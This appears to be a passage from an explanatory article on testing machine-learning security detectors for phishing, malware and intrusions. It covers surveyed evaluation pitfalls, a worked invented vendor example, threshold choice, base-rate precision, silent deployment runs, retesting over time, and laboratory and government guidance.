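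Such a system needs too much computing to check every file. Moirae mostly used between 100,000 and a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per app. At 500,000 tokens each, the 606,000 files in EMBER2024's twelve-week test would take about 300 billion. A company would have to screen apps with a lightweight classifier and send only the doubtful ones to the agents. The agents would never see malware that the classifier confidently passes as harmless, as ageing classifiers do with most new families.

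## What should a test show before such a classifier is trusted?

A test should show that the classifier's error rates hold on data from another source, at a threshold its developers fixed beforehand. It should also show that those rates are low enough for the classifier's intended use, given how common malicious cases are at the site where it will run. Published tests seldom show all of this, even at the most selective conferences.

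In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp and colleagues measured how common weak tests are by checking 30 papers for ten pitfalls. The papers came from the previous ten years of the field's four top conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently and a third settled disputes, with doubtful cases decided in the paper's favour. The reviewers mostly agreed before they discussed a paper (0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and values above 0.8 count as reliable).

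Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias, meaning data that don't represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, which includes what earlier sections called leakage, was at least partly present in 73%, and laboratory-only testing in more than half. Only 22% of all the instances of pitfalls were discussed in the paper where they occurred.

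The 30 papers were chosen as representative examples, not at random, and some are about tasks other than detection, such as finding bugs in source code. The 90% figure therefore isn't an estimate for all detector papers, though papers in less selective venues probably don't do better.

Arp and colleagues also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied, covering 13 of the 30 papers. All of them accepted that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and they named 2.77 pitfalls on average. Their agreement with the reviewers' findings averaged 63%, and 92% said that security papers in general often rely on laboratory tests alone. Those who replied were presumably more sympathetic to the survey than those who didn't.

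*Chasing Shadows* (2025) extended this kind of survey to security research involving large language models. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in security, it checked 72 papers for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers judged at least likely to be present. The two surveys used different lists of pitfalls, so the change from "at least three" per paper to "at least one" isn't evidence of progress.

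### Eight tests, cheapest first

Suppose a vendor claims that its classifier is "99.6% accurate on a balanced URL dataset". The dataset has 100,000 links, half of them phishing, and the vendor tested the classifier on a random fifth. The classifier missed 30 of the 10,000 phishing links and flagged 50 of the 10,000 harmless ones. A company wants to run it on the 100,000 links that arrive in its mail each day, and expects one in 1,000 to be phishing.

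| Test | Failure it exposes | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a one-feature rule | The dataset is too easy | The rule scores nearly as well |
| Split by campaign, source or date | Near-copies in training and test data | The score falls |
| Remove suspect features | Shortcuts | The score collapses without them |
| Use data from another source | The model learned how someone collected the data | Many more harmless items set off alarms |
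| Fix the threshold beforehand | Tuning on the test data | The false-positive rate misses its target |
| Restate precision at the expected base rate | Rare attacks | Most alarms are false |
| Run silently on the site's own traffic | Local habits that no dataset contains | The same harmless items set off alarms repeatedly |
| Keep checking after launch | Ageing | Recall or alarm counts drift |

The next table shows how the invented classifier might perform. The precision column already accounts for the company's base rate, using the formula given earlier.

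| Test | Phishing caught | Harmless links flagged | Accuracy if half are phishing | Precision at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's random split | 99.7% | 0.5% | 99.6% | 17% |
| Each domain on one side of the split, later months for testing | 97% | 1% | 98.0% | 9% |
| The same, with suspect features removed | 93% | 3% | 95.0% | 3% |
| Links from another source | 84% | 6% | 89.0% | 1.4% |
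| The same links, with a stricter threshold fixed beforehand | 55% | 0.4% | 77.3% | 12% |

Comparing the classifier with a one-feature rule takes a few minutes. On this dataset, the rule "any link with a path is phishing" is 97.1% accurate, because most of the harmless links are home pages. The vendor's 99.6% is only 2.5 points better than a rule nobody would deploy. The classifier may still be good, but this dataset can't show that.

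Arp and colleagues give a real example from another security task, finding vulnerabilities in source code. They compared VulDeePecker, a neural network, with a linear classifier that had about an eighteenth as many parameters. When both wrongly flagged 2.9% of safe snippets, the linear classifier caught 96.3% of vulnerable ones and VulDeePecker caught 81.8%. The areas under their ROC curves were almost equal, at 0.986 and 0.984, so comparing only the areas would not have shown the difference.

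A stricter split requires one more round of training and reduces the coverage of attack types. Campos needed at least two campaigns of every attack type to hold one out, and so had to merge similar attacks or drop the types with only one campaign. A dataset with only one campaign of an attack can't be used to test whether a detector would recognize the same attack carried out by someone else.

**Suspect features** can be removed from the test data alone, to measure how much a classifier relies on them, or from the training data as well, to measure how well it performs without them. Arp and colleagues tried both on two systems that identify programmers from their code. Many of the programmers had pasted the same unused template into every file. Stripping unused code from the test files alone cut accuracy by 48%, so the systems relied heavily on it. After retraining without it, accuracy was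 only 6% to 7% below the original, so the remaining code still contained plenty of real signal.

Blanking the path in the test links might cut the invented classifier's accuracy to 71%, while retraining it without paths gives the 95.0% in the table. Paths are a normal part of links, so dropping them isn't necessarily the best fix. The vendor would do better to collect harmless links that have paths.

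**Data from another source** take more work, because someone has to collect and label them. *Fixing the Foundations* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2023) ranks three kinds of evaluation for intrusion detectors. The usual one stays within a single dataset, a better one trains and tests on separate datasets with compatible features, and the ideal one uses real-world traffic, which privacy rules often make unavailable. A company that buys a detector has an advantage over most researchers because it already holds its own traffic. In the example, 89.0% accuracy may still look respectable, but flagging 6% of harmless links means about 6,000 false alarms a day.

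**The threshold** should be chosen on a separate validation set, and both the recall and the false-positive rate should then be reported on the test set. Malware research has often not done this. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, found that earlier papers either picked the threshold on the test set or didn't explain how they had picked it. Researchers who pick it on the test set can find the point where exactly 0.1% of harmless files set off an alarm and report the recall there. An operator can't do this, because the operator has to choose the threshold before the files arrive.

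The difference can exceed 30% of the reported recall. On a dataset of 20 million files from the security company Sophos, Nguyen and colleagues chose a threshold for boosted trees to keep false positives under 0.1%, and left a safety margin of a tenth. The actual rate was 0.149%. They propose a score that subtracts the relative overshoot from recall:

C = recall − max(actual rate − target rate, 0) / target rate

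The boosted trees had a recall of 52.6% but exceeded the limit by 49%, so their C is only about 0.03. A neural network tested on the same files stayed under the limit, so its C equals its recall, 94.4%.

In the invented case, the vendor sets a threshold that gives a 0.1% false-positive rate on its old data, and the rate on the new source is 0.4%. With this threshold, accuracy on a balanced test falls from 89.0% to 77.3%, but precision in the company's mail is almost nine times higher. A buyer who compared the two settings by accuracy would choose the worse one for this job.

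**Restating precision** takes only simple arithmetic, but the result is only as accurate as the error rates used, so it should come after the tests that correct them. At the last setting in the table, the company would get about 55 real alarms and 400 false ones a day.

**A silent run**, in which the detector scores live traffic but nobody acts on its alarms, finds errors that no public dataset contains. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes a production detector for malicious macros in Office documents. At its first deployment it flagged 58 harmless files that the business depended on, and newer versions of the model kept flagging them. Raising the threshold enough to clear them would have let through almost every file. The study tested on a fifth of its 1.1 million documents, so even if all 58 files had been in the test set, they would have made up less than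 0.03% of it.

In a silent run on the company's mail, the hypothetical classifier might raise 700 false alarms a day instead of 400, with the extra 300 all caused by sign-in links from the payroll provider. A single exception for those links would remove the extra alarms. If the company had started blocking immediately, staff would have discovered the problem when the links were blocked on payday.

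The test run needs time, because learning what is normal on a network takes at least several weeks, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which covers software that collects security logs and software that responds to them automatically. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* also warns that if an intruder is already inside, the organization may record the intruder's activity as normal.

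**Checking after launch** continues for as long as the classifier is in use, and missed attacks are the hardest errors to find. At 55% recall, the invented classifier misses 45 phishing links a day among the roughly 99,500 links it lets through, or about one in 2,200, so a random sample would turn up very few of them. The company can instead send itself known phishing links every week and count how many get through, although this tests only tricks it already knows about. It can also check the links that scored just under the threshold.

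### How many harmless items are enough?

If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless items, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is because a detector with a true rate of F has a (1 − F)ⁿ chance of raising no false alarms, and that chance falls to 5% when F is roughly 3/n. Zero false alarms in 30,000 harmless items therefore bounds the rate at about 0.01%, which would still allow ten false alarms a day on the company's mail.

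Estimating a low error rate takes far more data than showing that it is below some limit. Nguyen and colleagues distrust any result where the size of the test set times the target rate is below 100. The standard error is about 10% for a count of 100 errors and 50% for a count of four. By this rule, measuring a rate of 0.01% takes about a million items. Even with 2.8 million harmless files in the test set, their own strictest target, 0.001%, does not meet the rule, and the neural network's result there rests on about a dozen wrongly flagged files.

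The test items also have to be independent, unlike the monthly copies of the same websites in the phishing test by Ji and colleagues. Flows from the same attack campaign aren't independent either, so a detector that catches all 14 campaigns in CIC-IDS2017 could still miss up to 19% of new campaigns, however many flows each one contains.

### What happens when the alarm goes off

How much evidence is enough depends on what an alarm sets in motion. Let p be the chance that a given alarm is real, A the cost of acting on a false one, and M the loss from ignoring a real one. Acting costs (1 − p)A on average and ignoring costs pM, so acting is worthwhile when

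p > A / (A + M)

If checking an alarm takes $5 of an analyst's time and a missed phishing link costs $500 on average, an alarm is worth checking when it has at least a 1% chance of being real. If the response is to disconnect a server, which costs $20,000 when the alarm is false, and a missed intrusion there costs $60,000, the chance has to be at least 25%. These amounts are made up, and real ones are hard to estimate, but a detector could easily be accurate enough for the first use and not for the second.

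When a detector only ranks alerts for an analyst, the order matters more than the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues accept whole-curve measures such as ROC AUC for this purpose, though the share of real attacks among the alerts an analyst has time to read would be a more direct measure. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that organizations typically set the false-positive rate so that their experts can look at every alert, and uses 5% as its example. For the company with 100,000 links a day, 5% would mean about 5,000 false alerts. A team that can check 200 a day needs a rate no higher than 0.2%.

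A classifier that shows warnings to users needs higher precision, so Google set its phishing classifier's threshold to favour precision. The test should include many ordinary, little-known sites as well as popular ones. Missed attacks matter less if another filter can catch them.

With automatic blocking, nobody is there to catch a mistake, so it needs a tight bound on false positives, measured on the site's own traffic, and a quick way to undo a block. The 2025 Australian guidance warns that a badly configured system may mistake regular behaviour for an attack and disrupt services. According to the guidance, automated response is usually unsuitable for organizations that have only recently begun analysing their logs or lack an experienced security team. A company could start with ranking and move on to warnings or blocking for the kinds of alarm that prove nearly always right.

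### One site, for a limited time

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on the model, its threshold, the software that computes its features and the traffic it meets. Its precision also depends on how common attacks are. A useful test report would therefore include the version, threshold and traffic, for example: "Version 3, at threshold 0.92, on this company's mail in March, flagged 0.7% of harmless links and caught 55% of planted phishing links." A new version, a different threshold or the acquisition of another company would each be a reason to test again.

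The date matters even if the company changes nothing. AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory that tests security products, ran four rounds of phishing tests in 2025 with 1,000 phishing addresses in total. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) gives these block rates:

| Product | January | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avast Free Antivirus | 94% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
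| Google Chrome | 70% | 63% | 50% | 41% |
| Sophos Home Premium | 86% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Opera | 45% | 53% | 72% | 74% |

With about 250 addresses in each round, chance alone would move a score by roughly three points, so it can't account for Chrome's fall of 29 points. Harder phishing pages might explain some of the fall, but not all of it, since Opera improved over the same months. These are complete products with block lists and cloud lookups, so the figures don't show how their classifiers aged. Anyone still relying on the January result in November would have been badly wrong about two of the four products.

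How soon to retest a detector depends on how fast its performance has declined before. Three months without a check may be fine for Windows malware, where the measured loss was a few points a year, but too long for phishing. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a detector is working. According to the Australian guidance, a failed query returns no report, which staff can mistake for a quiet network.

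### What laboratories and agencies ask for now

To earn AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Certification Test 2025* label, a product must block at least 85% of phishing sites and pass a false-alarm check on legitimate ones, such as online banks. The 2026 round used 275 phishing addresses and 200 banking addresses and allowed no false alarms, according to TechRadar's *NordVPN's next-gen antivirus aces independent testing with a 96% phishing block rate* (2026). By the 3/n rule, zero false alarms on 200 sites bounds the false-positive rate at only 1.5%. A product that wrongly blocked 0.3% of such sites would pass more than half the time. The check protects users from the most damaging mistakes, and the phishing half is demanding because the addresses are live and the laboratory chooses them.

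For malware, AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products. It checked whether each threat changed the test computer, and lowered the awards of products with many false alarms. The first two months had 200 cases, according to AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), so a gap of one or two cases between products means very little.

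Government guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends local testing instead of a pass mark. The Centre says vendor claims, demonstrations and limited testing aren't enough. Organizations should test an AI tool in their own environment before production, under realistic conditions that include noisy data and malicious activity, and then watch for drift. It also says a human should approve high-impact actions, and the tool should act alone only where the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. The Centre's suggested questions for vendors cover much of the list above, including what measured results they have from operational use and which security activities the AI improves compared with existing non-AI methods. The last question is a more general form of the one-feature rule.

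None of this specifies how low the false-positive rate must be or how many harmless items a buyer should test. The American agencies haven't filled the gap. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, worked with the Australians on the 2025 documents, according to its *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*. The main text on the subject from NIST, the US standards agency, is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), which predates nearly all the research discussed here. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft, and it had not begun a replacement as of July 2022. It took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, which includes the use of AI for defence.

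### Can a flawed benchmark still pick the better method?

Researchers can reasonably object that few of them have a company's traffic to test on, and that a public dataset at least gives everyone the same problem. If the dataset's flaws raise every score by the same amount, the best method still ranks first. Arp and colleagues themselves call controlled experiments a legitimate way to examine particular aspects of a method.

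Shared tests are also rarer than they seem. Dalton and colleagues found 63 phishing datasets on five hosting sites, but only six had both the address and the code of each page. Most of the others had no standard test set, so two papers that name the same dataset may have tested on different links. PhreshPhish provides fixed test sets at several base rates, partly to solve this problem, and a careful comparison on them is better evidence than many 99% scores on private tests.

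Benchmark flaws don't affect every method equally. Near-copies in the data favour deep decision trees over shallow ones, and the errors in CIC-IDS2017 hurt a linear model far more than a random forest. A ranking by benchmark score can therefore favour the model that benefits most from the flaws. When the leading models are only a few hundredths of a point apart, this is a likelier explanation for their order than better detection.

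Comparisons are safer when the gap is large or when only one thing changes, such as the split, the threshold or a single feature. Much of the evidence against random splits comes from such experiments on the same flawed public datasets. Campos offers the results as a guide to realistic expectations and does not claim to show how the detectors would perform once deployed.
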